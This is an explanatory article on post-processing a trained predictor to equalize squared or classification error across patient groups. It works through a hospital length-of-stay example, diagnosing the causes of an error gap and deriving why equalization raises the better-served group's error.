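# Adjusting a trained predictor's outputs to equalize error across groups

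## Equal error across groups and why a trained predictor misses it

A predictor trained on past records usually makes larger errors for some groups of people than for others. Post-processing, one remedy from the field of algorithmic fairness, leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its outputs until a chosen measure of error is equal across groups. The adjustment rule may differ from group to group. Researchers first developed the method on credit scores and have since tried it on hospital models.

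Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict, at admission, how many days each patient will stay. Group 1 makes up 70% of patients and group 0 the other 30%. The model's mean squared error (MSE, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) is 4 in group 1 and 9 in group 0. Taking square roots, the model typically misses by about two days in group 1 and three in group 0, so staff who use its predictions to plan beds and home care will plan worse for group 0.

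These figures are made up, but real hospital models show gaps of this kind, and the groups affected vary from model to model. *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning* reports less accurate predictions for patients over 80 and for patients with many other illnesses, but similar accuracy across sexes, ethnic groups and levels of deprivation. In *Equitable Length of Stay Prediction for Patients with Learning Disabilities* (2024), however, a length-of-stay model performed unequally across ethnic groups.

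$X$ stands for the features, which are the model's input data about a patient, $A$ for the group (0 or 1) and $Y$ for the actual stay. The predictor $f$ uses the features to predict the stay, and some predictors also take $A$ as an input. A loss measures how far one prediction is from the outcome, here by the squared difference, and the group error is the average loss over the members of one group. Error parity requires a chosen group error to be the same in every group. The error gap is the difference between the two groups' errors, which is 5 in the hospital example.

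The group share $p_a$ is the fraction of all patients in group $a$, so $p_0 = 0.3$. The group propensity $\pi_a(x)$ is the probability that a patient with features $x$ belongs to group $a$. Suppose 35% of patients arrive as emergencies, the rest are planned admissions, and 60% of the emergencies belong to group 0. Then $\pi_0(\text{emergency}) = 0.6$, twice the group's share, and $\pi_0(\text{planned})$ is about 0.14.

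The last ingredient is the conditional variance $\sigma^2(x,a)$: how much the outcome varies among people with the same features and the same group. Five patients with identical charts might stay 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 days. Their mean is 5 and their variance is 10, and a model that sees only the chart has to give all five the same number. *Network analytics and machine learning for predicting length of stay* gives an idea of where such variation comes from. Its model for elderly patients with chronic diseases missed by 4.0 days on average, but by 8.2 days for patients who stayed a single day. Only 53% of those one-day patients had left on medical orders. The others may have transferred elsewhere or run out of money, and nobody knew that at admission. (Part of the 8.2 is arithmetic, since any sensible model overshoots on the stays that turn out shortest.)

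### Noise floor and model error

Write $\mu(x,a)$ for the true conditional mean, the average stay of patients in group $a$ with features $x$. One patient's error then splits in two:

$$Y - f = (Y - \mu) + (\mu - f)$$

Square both sides and average over patients who share the same $x$ and $a$. The first piece averages to $\sigma^2(x,a)$. The second piece is the same for all of these patients, so it stays $(\mu - f)^2$. The cross term is $2(\mu - f)$ times the average of $Y - \mu$, and that average is zero because $\mu$ is the mean. Averaging over the whole group gives

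$$\text{MSE}_a = \underbrace{E[\sigma^2(X,a) \mid A=a]}_{\text{noise floor}} + \underbrace{E[(\mu(X,a) - f)^2 \mid A=a]}_{\text{model error}}$$

With the five identical charts, predicting 5 days gives an MSE of 10. Predicting 6 adds the squared distance of 1, for an MSE of 11. Since model error is never negative, the noise floor is the lowest MSE that any predictor using these features can reach in that group, and the predictor that reaches it is the conditional mean. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the general result that the conditional expectation minimizes squared loss among all real-valued scores.

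Two groups can have different floors. In the emergency example, suppose the variance of a stay is 12 after an emergency admission and 2 after a planned one, in both groups. The propensities above imply that emergencies make up 70% of group 0 (0.6 × 0.35 / 0.3) and 20% of group 1. Group 0's floor is then 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 = 9, and group 1's is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. So a perfect model would produce exactly the gap the hospital sees, even if group membership made no difference to anyone's stay given the type of admission.

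The same MSEs of 9 and 4 could also arise if both groups' floors are 4 and group 0's other 5 points are model error. Training can easily produce this result because it minimizes the average loss over everybody, which in the hospital is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.5. Reducing group 1's MSE by one point lowers that average by 0.7, while the same reduction for group 0 lowers it by only 0.3. A model too simple to fit both groups well will therefore tend to fit the larger one. The objective doesn't include the gap between the groups, so there is no reason to expect training to close it.

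Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, carry out this split for several kinds of error and further divide model error into a part due to an ill-suited type of model and a part due to limited training data. They also prove that if the floors differ, no model can have equal expected errors unless it gets additional information or departs from the best predictor. In the hospital example, with floors of 9 and 4, group 0's error cannot go below 9 with the present features, so equality means raising group 1's error to at least 9.

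It is harder to say how often the floor is the cause in practice. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* compares forecasting methods on intensive-care data. One neural network had a root mean squared error of 0.104 for the most severely ill patients and 0.072 for the rest, which makes its MSE about twice as large for the first group. The other types of model, from a classical time-series method to other neural networks, also did worse on the sickest patients, and the study attributes this to these patients' irregular and often missing measurements. This suggests a higher floor but doesn't prove one, since all of the models learned from the same records and could share the same weakness.

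### What people ask to equalize

MSE is one of several ways to measure error for a prediction in days. *FairMT* (2025), a paper on training one model for many tasks, notes that group fairness in regression has no universally adopted metric, and it defines error parity with the average absolute error. *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub’s case prediction models* goes further and looks for differences in the distribution of errors. The choice of metric can change whether two groups count as having equal error. If one group has errors of 2, 2 and 2 days and another has errors of 0, 0 and 6, their average absolute errors are equal, but their MSEs are 4 and 12.

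Many hospital tools give a probability instead. Let $Y = 1$ now mean that the patient stays longer than a week, and suppose this happens to half of group 0 and a fifth of group 1. The usual loss for probabilities is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If a patient does stay long, the loss is 0.22 for a prediction of 0.8 and 1.61 for a prediction of 0.2. Adjustments to probabilities often work on the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability divided by one minus it, which turns 0.5 into 0, 0.8 into 1.39 and 0.2 into −1.39. An analyst can add any number to the log-odds and the resulting probability will still be between 0 and 1.

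Calibration does not guarantee equal error, though people often confuse the two. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so 80% of the patients given a 0.8 probability of a long stay do stay long. Suppose 50% of patients in group 0 and 20% in group 1 stay long, and a model gives every patient their group's rate as a prediction. The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it cannot tell one patient from another within a group, and its log loss is 0.69 in group 0 and 0.50 in group 1.

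When staff act on a probability they usually set a threshold and flag everyone above it, say for a visit from a discharge planner. Three rates then matter:

- The overall error rate is the fraction of patients whom the model gets wrong in either direction.
- The true positive rate is the fraction of long-stay patients whom it flags.
- The false positive rate is the fraction of short-stay patients whom it flags.

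Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named the two best-known criteria in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well. Demographic parity, an older criterion that they argue against, requires flagging the same share of each group, regardless of outcomes.

The hospital in the table below has 300 patients in group 0 and 700 in group 1. The first row is fixed, and the other four are alternative rules for flagging group 1.

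| | Long stays flagged | Short stays flagged | Error rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 120 of 150 | 15 of 150 | 15% | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Group 1, equal error rate | 63 of 140 | 28 of 560 | 15% | 45% | 5% | 13% |
| Group 1, equal opportunity | 112 of 140 | 28 of 560 | 8% | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Group 1, equalized odds | 112 of 140 | 56 of 560 | 12% | 80% | 10% | 24% |
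| Group 1, demographic parity | 133 of 140 | 182 of 560 | 27% | 95% | 32.5% | 45% |

A hospital that equalizes the overall error rate can send a planner to 80% of the long-stay patients in one group and 45% in the other. Equalized odds, the strictest error criterion here, still leaves overall error rates of 15% in group 0 and 12% in the other group, because long stays are more common in group 0 and the model misses long stays more often than it wrongly flags short ones. The table has no column for log loss because log loss depends on the model's predicted probabilities, so two models with identical counts can differ in it.

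In real data, which group looks worse off can depend on which errors are counted. Chen and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and judged it well calibrated for both sexes. Its overall error rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for men, and its false positive rate was also higher for men (11.1% against 3.3%). But among people who did earn that much, it missed 44.8% of the women and 38.8% of the men. The margins of error on the last two figures overlap, so the reversal is tentative. Going by these figures, someone trying to equalize overall error rates would set out to help the men, while equal opportunity would require helping the women.

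Unlike the other criteria, demographic parity equalizes the predictions themselves, without comparing them to outcomes. A model that was always right would flag 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, so it would satisfy every error criterion but fail demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues make this objection, and add that demographic parity allows a lender to accept qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other as long as the acceptance rates match.

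For numeric predictions, Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models*, describe their equal-MSE constraint as "similar to" demographic parity. The two are probably similar only in that both compare whole groups without first sorting people by outcome. Neither implies the other. If group 0 really does stay two days longer on average, perfect predictions have an MSE of zero in both groups, but their averages differ by two days. Predicting five days for every patient gives both groups identical predictions, but the MSEs differ if actual stays vary more around five days in one group.

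### Where to intervene

An analyst can pursue one of these equalities at three stages. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for example by giving more weight to records from an under-represented group. In-processing changes the training. *FairMT*, for example, adds a penalty for any group whose error exceeds that of the best-served group. Post-processing changes only the trained predictor's outputs. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a review of clinical studies, uses the same three stages but adds an earlier one, algorithm design, in which an analyst might choose a different outcome to predict.

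Adjusting the outputs is attractive mainly because both of the other routes require retraining the model. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of treatment for opioid use disorder, recommends post-processing when the model is fixed, as when a vendor supplies it. Vendor-supplied models are common. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among surveyed US hospitals using predictive AI, 80% had models from the vendor of their electronic records and half used models they had built themselves (many used both).

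Most research on reducing bias in clinical models changes how the model is trained instead of adjusting its outputs. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* counted 267 papers that tried to reduce bias, of which 65.9% used in-processing and 11.6% used post-processing. Few clinical papers compare the two approaches directly. In one that does, the length-of-stay study of patients with learning disabilities, adjusting thresholds on the outputs reduced some of the differences between ethnic groups more than training under a fairness constraint did, but one cohort doesn't settle which approach is better.

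Adjusting only the outputs also limits which errors can be corrected. If the model predicts stays that are two days too short for everyone in group 0, adding two days to their predictions fixes the error. But an adjustment that uses only the prediction and the group cannot distinguish two patients in the same group who received the same prediction, even if their charts pointed to different stays.

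Post-processing for equal error rates goes back to Hardt and colleagues. They derived new decisions from only an existing model's score and the person's group, using different thresholds for different groups and, where equalized odds required it, some randomization. Fitting the rule requires data on scores, groups and outcomes, but applying it requires only a new person's score and group, so the buyer of a model needs neither its code nor its training data. Ten years later, *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes post-processing as a standard tool for enforcing constraints on error rates. But Hardt and colleagues focused on yes-or-no decisions, and a predicted length of stay in days has no threshold to adjust. For squared error, Nabi and colleagues derived a formula that shifts the predictions themselves by an amount that depends on the conditional variances,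 the group shares and the group propensities.

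## Measuring the error gap and finding its cause

A formula for equalizing errors treats the gap as known and fixed. The hospital has only an estimate of its gap, from a limited number of patients, and part of the gap may come from faults in the model that could be repaired without making anyone else's predictions worse. Before adjusting anything, the hospital should check how precise its estimate is and how much of the gap comes from such faults.

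### How uncertain is the gap?

The errors must come from held-out patients, whose records were not used in training. A flexible model partly memorizes its training records, so its errors on them are smaller than its errors on new patients, and the size of this difference may differ between the two groups.

Suppose the hospital has 200 held-out patients in group 0 and 1,000 in group 1. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, depends on how much the squared errors vary from patient to patient. If the errors are roughly normal with mean zero and variance $v$, their fourth power averages $3v^2$, so the squared error has a variance of $3v^2 - v^2 = 2v^2$. Averaging over $n$ patients divides that by $n$, which gives

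$$\text{SE}(\text{MSE}_a) = \text{MSE}_a \times \sqrt{2/n_a}$$

The standard error is 9 × √(2/200) = 0.90 for group 0 and 4 × √(2/1000) = 0.18 for group 1. Because the two samples are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(0.90² + 0.18²), or about 0.92. The 95% interval for the gap of 5 runs from 3.2 to 6.8. Chen and colleagues recommend the corresponding test, which divides the gap by its standard error. The result is 5.4, far above the usual cutoff of 1.96, so the gap is real, though the width of the interval leaves its size uncertain.

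Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from group 0. With 2,600 patients in group 0, that group's standard error would fall to 0.25, but group 1's contribution would keep the standard error of the gap at 0.31. Reducing the gap's standard error to 0.25 would take about 5,300 group 0 patients if group 1 stays at 1,000. Sampling the groups in proportion to their MSEs would achieve the same standard error with 3,700 patients in group 0 and 1,700 in group 1, about 900 fewer in total.

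Lengths of stay are not normally distributed, because a few patients stay for a very long time. The 2 in the formula is the kurtosis minus one for a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the errors divided by their squared variance. If the hospital's errors have a kurtosis of 9, the standard error doubles and the interval becomes 1.4 to 8.6. The bootstrap is safer than the formula. It redraws patients with replacement within each group a few thousand times, recomputes the gap each time, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, reports a confidence interval with every metric.

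A true positive rate depends only on people who had the outcome, so the sample size that matters is the number of such cases in the smaller group, as Roy, Girmachew and Chavan point out in *KAISEN* (2026). If 100 of the 200 held-out patients in group 0 stay longer than a week, a true positive rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. In *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of vendor-controlled early-warning systems, one group had 42 people in the test set, and its true positive rate of 0.67 had an interval from 0.44 to 0.88.

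A gap that fails a significance test may still exist. With 20 patients in group 0, the hospital's interval would run from about −0.6 to 10.6, which includes zero. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted the same gap in groups of different sizes and detected it in about 9% of runs with 5 members and 95% with 120. It advises treating an undetected gap in a small group as unresolved, and reporting the group's size and the smallest gap the test could have found. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate that if a classifier turns down 90% of people, a test of equal acceptance rates cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if everyone in the group is turned down. Acting on a gap this uncertain risks adjusting the wrong group.

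### What can cause it

Model error has more than one source. To separate them, imagine training the same algorithm on many different samples of the same size, and let $\bar f$ be the average of the resulting predictions for a patient. Chen and colleagues' decomposition for squared error, averaged over those training samples, is

$$\text{MSE}_a = \underbrace{E[\sigma^2(X,a) \mid A=a]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{E[(\mu - \bar f)^2 \mid A=a]}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{E[(\bar f - f)^2 \mid A=a]}_{\text{variance}}$$

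If a patient's true expected stay is 5 days and three training runs predict 6, 7 and 8 days, the average prediction is 7, so the bias is (7 − 5)² = 4. The variance of the predictions is 0.67. The bias and variance add up to 4.67, which is the average of the squared distances from 5 (1, 4 and 9).

The error gap is the sum of the differences in noise, bias and variance between the groups. A different type of model can reduce bias, more data can reduce variance, and more informative features can reduce noise. The hospital should also look for two causes that the formula doesn't show separately. One is a constant offset, such as predicting a day too few for everyone in group 0, which counts as bias but is much easier to fix than other bias. The other is error in the recorded outcomes, which the decomposition assumes are correct. Chen and colleagues explicitly set biased labels aside.

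| Possible cause in group 0 | Test | Sign that it matters | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over- or under-prediction | Average the residuals | Mean clearly different from zero | Recentre |
| Too little data | Retrain on growing samples | Error still falling at full size | Collect more patients |
| Model too simple | Train a richer model on the same data | Group 0's error drops | Replace the model |
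| Features that say less | Add features | Group 0's error drops | Measure more |
| Labels measured worse | Re-measure a random sample of outcomes | More disagreement in group 0 | Correct the labels |

Estimating each group's noise floor directly would be simpler, but this is hard when there are many features. Chen and colleagues tried three methods on the census income data. The nearest-neighbour method, which compares people with similar records, put the unavoidable error rate at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. Another method put it below 4% for both sexes, which contradicts the first result for men. Both methods give men the higher upper bound, but neither is reliable enough to show how much of the gap is noise, so the tests work by elimination instead.

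### Recentring

A residual is the outcome minus the prediction, $Y - f$. If $m_a$ is the mean residual in group $a$, then

$$\text{MSE}_a = \text{Var}(Y - f \mid A=a) + m_a^2$$

Adding $m_a$ to every prediction in the group removes the second term and doesn't change the first. If group 0's predictions are one day too low on average, adding a day lowers its MSE from 9 to 8. If they are two days too low, adding two days lowers it from 9 to 5, and most of the gap disappears.

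Recentring comes first because it needs no retraining and leaves group 1's predictions unchanged. A hospital that skipped it would worsen group 1's predictions to match an error it could have removed by adding a constant. Recentring also makes the later tests easier to interpret, because an offset that persists as the training data grow looks just like a high noise floor.

Recentring makes no group worse off, but it does make some individual predictions worse. A patient in group 0 whose prediction was already correct now gets one that is a day too long. The shift is also an estimate. With a residual variance of 8 and 200 patients, its standard error is √(8/200) = 0.2 days, which adds about 0.04 to the MSE on average. So recentring is worthwhile only if the true offset is larger than about 0.2 days.

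Offsets matter for yes-or-no predictions too. If a model flags 30% of a group and only 20% have the outcome, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) applies this bound to intensive-care records from 12 hospitals. When the researchers added training data from a second hospital, accuracy in the minority groups tended to rise where the new data reduced the gap between predicted and actual rates. They also recalibrated the models' probabilities, using 200 patients for all groups together, which usually helped when the added data were well chosen. With the worst choice of added data, however, accuracy for patients recorded as "Other" fell by 3.4 percentage points without recalibration and by 13 with it. Their method fits a whole curve, which takes far more data than fitting one constant, but the result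 is a good reason to check any correction on patients whose data weren't used to fit it.

A group's residuals can average zero even when the model is consistently off for parts of the group, because the offsets cancel. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 days too few for group 0's emergency admissions, which make up 70% of the group, and 1.4 days too many for its planned admissions. The mean residual is zero, but the offsets add 0.84 to the group's MSE. *Multiaccuracy* (2018) describes a method that uses a small set of labelled data to find and correct such subgroup errors in a finished model. In its experiments, the corrections did not harm accuracy for populations that the model already classified well.

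*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents a formal test of whether two groups differ in their average residual, in the spread of their residuals, or in both. In simulations with 500 observations and two equal groups, the better version of the test correctly identified a pure difference in averages 89% of the time and a pure difference in spread 83% of the time. The test needs a reasonably large minority. For one fixed difference in averages, it detected the difference in 91% of runs when the minority had 100 members, but in only 32% when the minority had 50. Debelak reads a larger spread as a sign that the model has learned a group's features less well, but a higher noise floor would also widen the spread.

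### More data, or a better model

One way to check whether group 0 has too little data is to train the model on a quarter, half, and all of the records, and plot group 0's held-out error each time. Chen and colleagues did this for income prediction and found that the gap in false negative rates between men and women shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. In that case, adjusting the outputs of a model trained on 1,000 people would have reduced accuracy to close a gap that more data could have narrowed.

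Their experiment on book reviews is closer to the hospital's problem because it uses MSE. The task was to predict a rating from the text of a review, and only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The MSE was 0.358 for those reviews and 0.224 for reviews of books by men. When they added reviews of books by women and kept the number of reviews of books by men fixed, the error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. The gap apparently came from having too few reviews of women's books, and more data closed it without any adjustment to the outputs.

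Extending such a curve beyond the data is risky. Learning curves often follow $\alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose group 0's error falls from 10 to 8 when the training set quadruples. If each quadrupling halves the first term, $\delta$ is 6. If each quadrupling reduces it by only a quarter, $\delta$ is 2. Two points can't distinguish these cases, and even with many points the estimate of $\delta$ is unreliable. The plot is therefore better for judging whether more data would help now than for estimating $\delta$.

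Work from 2025 and 2026 gives more reason to plot before collecting more data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deleted members of the disadvantaged group from the training data in eight combinations of dataset and attribute, leaving the test data intact. Deleting 80% of the group did not change the gap in true positive rates by a statistically significant amount in any combination. Deleting the whole group widened the gap significantly in two and narrowed it in one. Six of the eight used logistic regression, a simple model that needs little data, so the gap might change more with a more flexible model.

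Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, kept the amount of training data fixed and varied one group's share of it from 0 to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on any, while a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none from that source. Neither a group's scarcity in the original data nor the model's poor initial performance on it predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share. They propose that a group's share matters when the model represents that group very differently from the others. Tan and colleagues likewise found no reliable link between a group's share of the training data and its accuracy. *Equitable Length of Stay Prediction for Patients with Learning Disabilities* attributes its gaps to the small number of minority records,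 which may well be right, but these results are a reason to test that explanation.

If the curve does keep falling, the hospital has to decide whose records to collect. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study a single linear model that must serve two groups, and prove that limited data can raise one group's error while lowering the other's. They find that if the features predict the outcome in similar ways in both groups, it is best to sample more heavily from groups with noisier outcomes, more variable features or a higher priority. If the relationships differ a lot, and the hospital doesn't already know how the features are distributed in each group, it should collect similar numbers of records from both.

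The next test is to train a richer model on the same records, such as one that lets age matter more after an emergency admission than after a planned one. The noise floor is the same for both models, so it cancels in the comparison. If the new model lowers group 0's error by 2 points, at least 2 points of the old model's error were model error. If the error doesn't change, that is weaker evidence against model error, because the new model may share the old one's flaws. Training a separate model for each group is another option, but when Chen and colleagues tried it in preliminary work, the error rose in both groups because each model was trained on fewer people.

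### Features and labels

A gap may come only from a different mix of patients in each group. To check this, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) suggest reweighting one group to resemble the other before comparing errors (*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*). The hospital would weight each group 1 patient by $\pi_0(x)/\pi_1(x)$, so that emergencies make up 70% of group 1, as they do in group 0. If the MSE is 12 for emergencies and 2 for planned admissions in both groups, reweighting raises group 1's MSE from 4 to 9, the same as group 0's. The model is then no worse for group 0 than for similar patients in group 1. Group 0's original error was higher because the model predicts emergency stays poorly and group 0 has more of them, so the hospital should look for features that help predict those stays.

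If a gap remains after reweighting, the features may be less informative about one group. Fallah and colleagues give the example of credit scores, which are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups. Chen and colleagues look for subgroups where the gap is concentrated. In their income data, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs but only 16% of the men, a much wider gap than in other occupations. They suggest recording those jobs in finer categories. When they predicted deaths in intensive care, error rates among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. More training data seemed unlikely to help for these patients, so they suggest adding laboratory results and fuller patient histories.

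Bad labels are the hardest cause to detect, because the hospital measures its errors against those same labels. Random recording errors raise the lowest MSE that any predictor can reach. For example, if group 0's recorded stays contain independent random errors with a variance of 2, every predictor's measured MSE in that group rises by 2. Systematic errors can be invisible in the measured errors. If the records understate every group 0 stay by a day, the model learns the shorter stays, the residuals average zero, and recentring changes nothing.

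*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows that an error gap measured on corrupted labels can be misleading. As deliberate corruption of one group's labels in a set of face images rose from 50% to 75%, the measured gap shrank from 11.4% to 10.0% while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. Equalizing the measured errors could have made the true gap worse.

Small amounts of mislabelling can matter more than missing data. In Ceccon and colleagues' income data, the gap in true positive rates between men and women was 0.08. Removing every woman from the training data raised the gap to 0.21, as did relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners. The damage was greatest where the other features revealed a person's group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) found the same pattern in medical images, where mislabelling one group did no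 statistically significant harm unless a model could tell the groups apart very well. The hospital can check for this risk by trying to predict group membership from its features. If the predictions are accurate, and there is any reason to doubt group 0's records, staff should re-measure a random sample of stays in both groups from the original charts.

Automated diagnoses of the cause also require caution. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic tool and tested it on synthetic patients, for whom they knew the true cause. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. But when they gave it the wrong list of features to examine, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was the cause, and nothing in its output indicated the failure.

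### When to adjust

Suppose the hospital runs these tests and finds that group 0's predictions are a day too short on average. Recentring them lowers the group's MSE from 9 to 8. The learning curve is already flat, so more patients won't help, but a richer model lowers the MSE to 6 and leaves group 1's at 4. New features change nothing, and the recorded stays match the charts. Equalizing error now means raising group 1's MSE from 4 to 6, rather than to 9 as with the original model. If the repairs had lowered group 0's MSE to 4, there would have been no gap left to adjust.

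Chen and colleagues hold that accepting worse predictions for equality makes sense only if the model is close to the best possible and no further useful features are available. A workable version of that rule is to post-process when the gap is clearly larger than the hospital will tolerate, the labels have passed a check, the predictions are centred in both groups, and the hospital can't afford more data, a richer model or new features that would lower group 0's error. A hospital with a vendor's model can't retrain it, but it can recentre the predictions and try to predict the remaining residuals from its own records. Any pattern it finds there is error it can remove before equalizing the rest. If a better model is a year away, adjusting the current one in the meantime is reasonable, but the new model will have a different gap and may need its own adjustment.

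## Shifting numeric predictions to equalize squared error

Suppose the hospital runs all of these tests and finds nothing to repair. Its predictions equal the true conditional mean $\mu(x,a)$ for every patient, so the MSEs of 9 and 4 are the two groups' noise floors. Suppose also that in both groups, planned stays average 2 days and emergency stays average 12. Emergencies make up 70% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, so the average stay is 9 days in group 0 and 4 days in group 1.

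Equal MSEs are easy to get if the predictions don't have to be useful. If the hospital predicts 7.5 days for every patient, both groups have an MSE of 32.25, which is the variance of the group's stays plus the squared distance between 7.5 and the group's average stay (30 + 1.5² in group 0 and 20 + 3.5² in group 1). *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* (2021) similarly shows that a constant prediction produces equal errors whenever the outcome has the same mean and variance in both groups. Because a constant prediction is useless for planning beds, the hospital wants the lowest overall MSE that any predictor with equal group MSEs can reach.

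Nabi and colleagues solve this problem in their paper's supplement. They write X for the group and W for the features, so readers who look up the formulas have to swap letters.

### Penalizing the gap

The method adds the gap to the quantity being minimized. Let $R(f) = p_0\,\text{MSE}_0 + p_1\,\text{MSE}_1$ be the overall MSE and $\Theta(f) = \text{MSE}_1 - \text{MSE}_0$ the gap, here with a sign. The penalized objective is

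$$R(f) + \lambda\,\Theta(f)$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much weight the gap gets in the objective, and can be negative. For each $\lambda$, the analyst finds the predictor that minimizes the objective, then looks for the $\lambda$ whose predictor has a gap of zero. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) applies the same method to causal definitions of fairness. It describes the minimizers for all values of $\lambda$ as a path that starts at the unconstrained predictor.

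To find a minimizer, nudge the predictor from $f$ to $f + \delta h$, where $h(x,a)$ is any function of the features and the group and $\delta$ is a small number. At a minimum, no nudge changes the objective to first order. The derivative of the overall MSE at $\delta = 0$ is

$$E[2(f - Y)h] = E[2(f - \mu)h]$$

We can replace the outcome $Y$ with $\mu$ because $f$ and $h$ are the same for all patients who share $x$ and $a$, and the average of $Y$ over those patients is $\mu$.

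The gap consists of the same squared errors with different weights. Averaging over group 1 alone amounts to weighting each of its members by $1/p_1$ in an average over everybody, and group 0's members get $-1/p_0$ because their MSE enters with a minus sign. Both weights fit into one expression, $C_a = (2a-1)/p_a$. The derivative of the gap is therefore $E[2C_A(f-\mu)h]$, and the two derivatives have to cancel:

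$$E[2(1 + \lambda C_A)(f - \mu)h] = 0 \quad \text{for every } h$$

One permissible choice of $h$ is $(1+\lambda C_a)(f-\mu)$ itself. The left side is then twice the average of a square, which is zero only if the square is zero for practically every patient. This gives the condition

$$(1 + \lambda C_a)\,(f(x,a) - \mu(x,a)) = 0$$

for every $x$ and both groups. (The April 2024 version of the supplement prints the derivative of the gap with the opposite sign, but its version of this condition is correct.)

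A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. In the hospital example, $C_1 = 1/0.7$ and $C_0 = -1/0.3$, so the first factor is zero for group 1 only at $\lambda = -0.7$ and for group 0 only at $\lambda = 0.3$. It can't be zero for both groups at once, so at least one group must get $f = \mu$. If both groups did, the result would be the original predictor, with its gap of 5. So one group keeps its best predictions, and the other group's predictions move away from $\mu$.

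The group with the higher noise floor keeps its best predictions. Here that is group 0, whose MSE can't go below 9, so $\lambda$ is −0.7 and group 1's MSE has to rise from 4 to 9. If the floors were swapped, group 1 would keep its best predictions and $\lambda$ would be 0.3.

Regrouping the penalized objective makes it easier to see what the multiplier does. The supplement doesn't take this step, but it needs only the definitions:

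$$R(f) + \lambda\,\Theta(f) = (p_0 - \lambda)\,\text{MSE}_0 + (p_1 + \lambda)\,\text{MSE}_1$$

Changing $\lambda$ moves weight from one group to the other. When $\lambda$ is between −0.7 and 0.3, both weights are positive, so the best predictor for each group is still $\mu$ and the gap stays at 5. At −0.7, group 1's weight is zero, so the objective is just group 0's MSE and group 1's predictions don't affect it. Below −0.7, group 1's weight is negative, and the objective falls without limit as group 1's predictions get worse.

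For several other constraints, Nabi and colleagues suggest trying many values of $\lambda$ and keeping the one that brings the gap closest to zero. Here that search would return the same predictor at every value until $\lambda$ reached −0.7, where the minimizer stops being unique, so an analyst has to solve for group 1's predictions directly.

### A proof without multipliers

The general theorem behind the method assumes that the derivative of the constraint, here $2C_a(f-\mu)$, is nonzero at the solution for practically everyone, but in this problem it is zero for all of group 0. Nabi and colleagues call the assumption sufficient but not necessary, so its failure here doesn't refute the result. Still, a proof that avoids the assumption is better, and there is a very short one that the supplement doesn't give.

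Take any predictor with equal MSEs. Its overall MSE is

$$p_0\,\text{MSE}_0 + p_1\,\text{MSE}_1 = (p_0 + p_1)\,\text{MSE}_0 = \text{MSE}_0$$

Group 0's MSE cannot fall below its noise floor of 9, so any predictor with equal MSEs in both groups has an overall MSE of at least 9, whatever algorithm produced it. A predictor reaches this bound if it predicts the conditional means in group 0 and has an MSE of 9 in group 1.

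The supplement checks second derivatives at this point and gives the penalized objective's as 2, but it should be $2(1+\lambda C_a)$, which is zero in group 1 at the solution. The short proof makes this check unnecessary. The proof also extends to any number of groups, with every group's MSE having to rise to the highest floor. If the hospital had a third group with an MSE of 5, that group's MSE would have to rise by 4.

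*Minimax group fairness algorithms and experiments* reaches a similar conclusion for error rates. A minimax model makes the largest group error as small as possible. The paper shows that every group does at least as well in such a model as in any model with equal errors, so if some group does strictly better in the minimax model, equality requires deliberately inflating errors. The hospital's original predictor is already minimax, because group 0's MSE cannot go below 9. Equalizing raises group 1's MSE by 5 without lowering group 0's, which is the kind of change the levelling-down objection is about.

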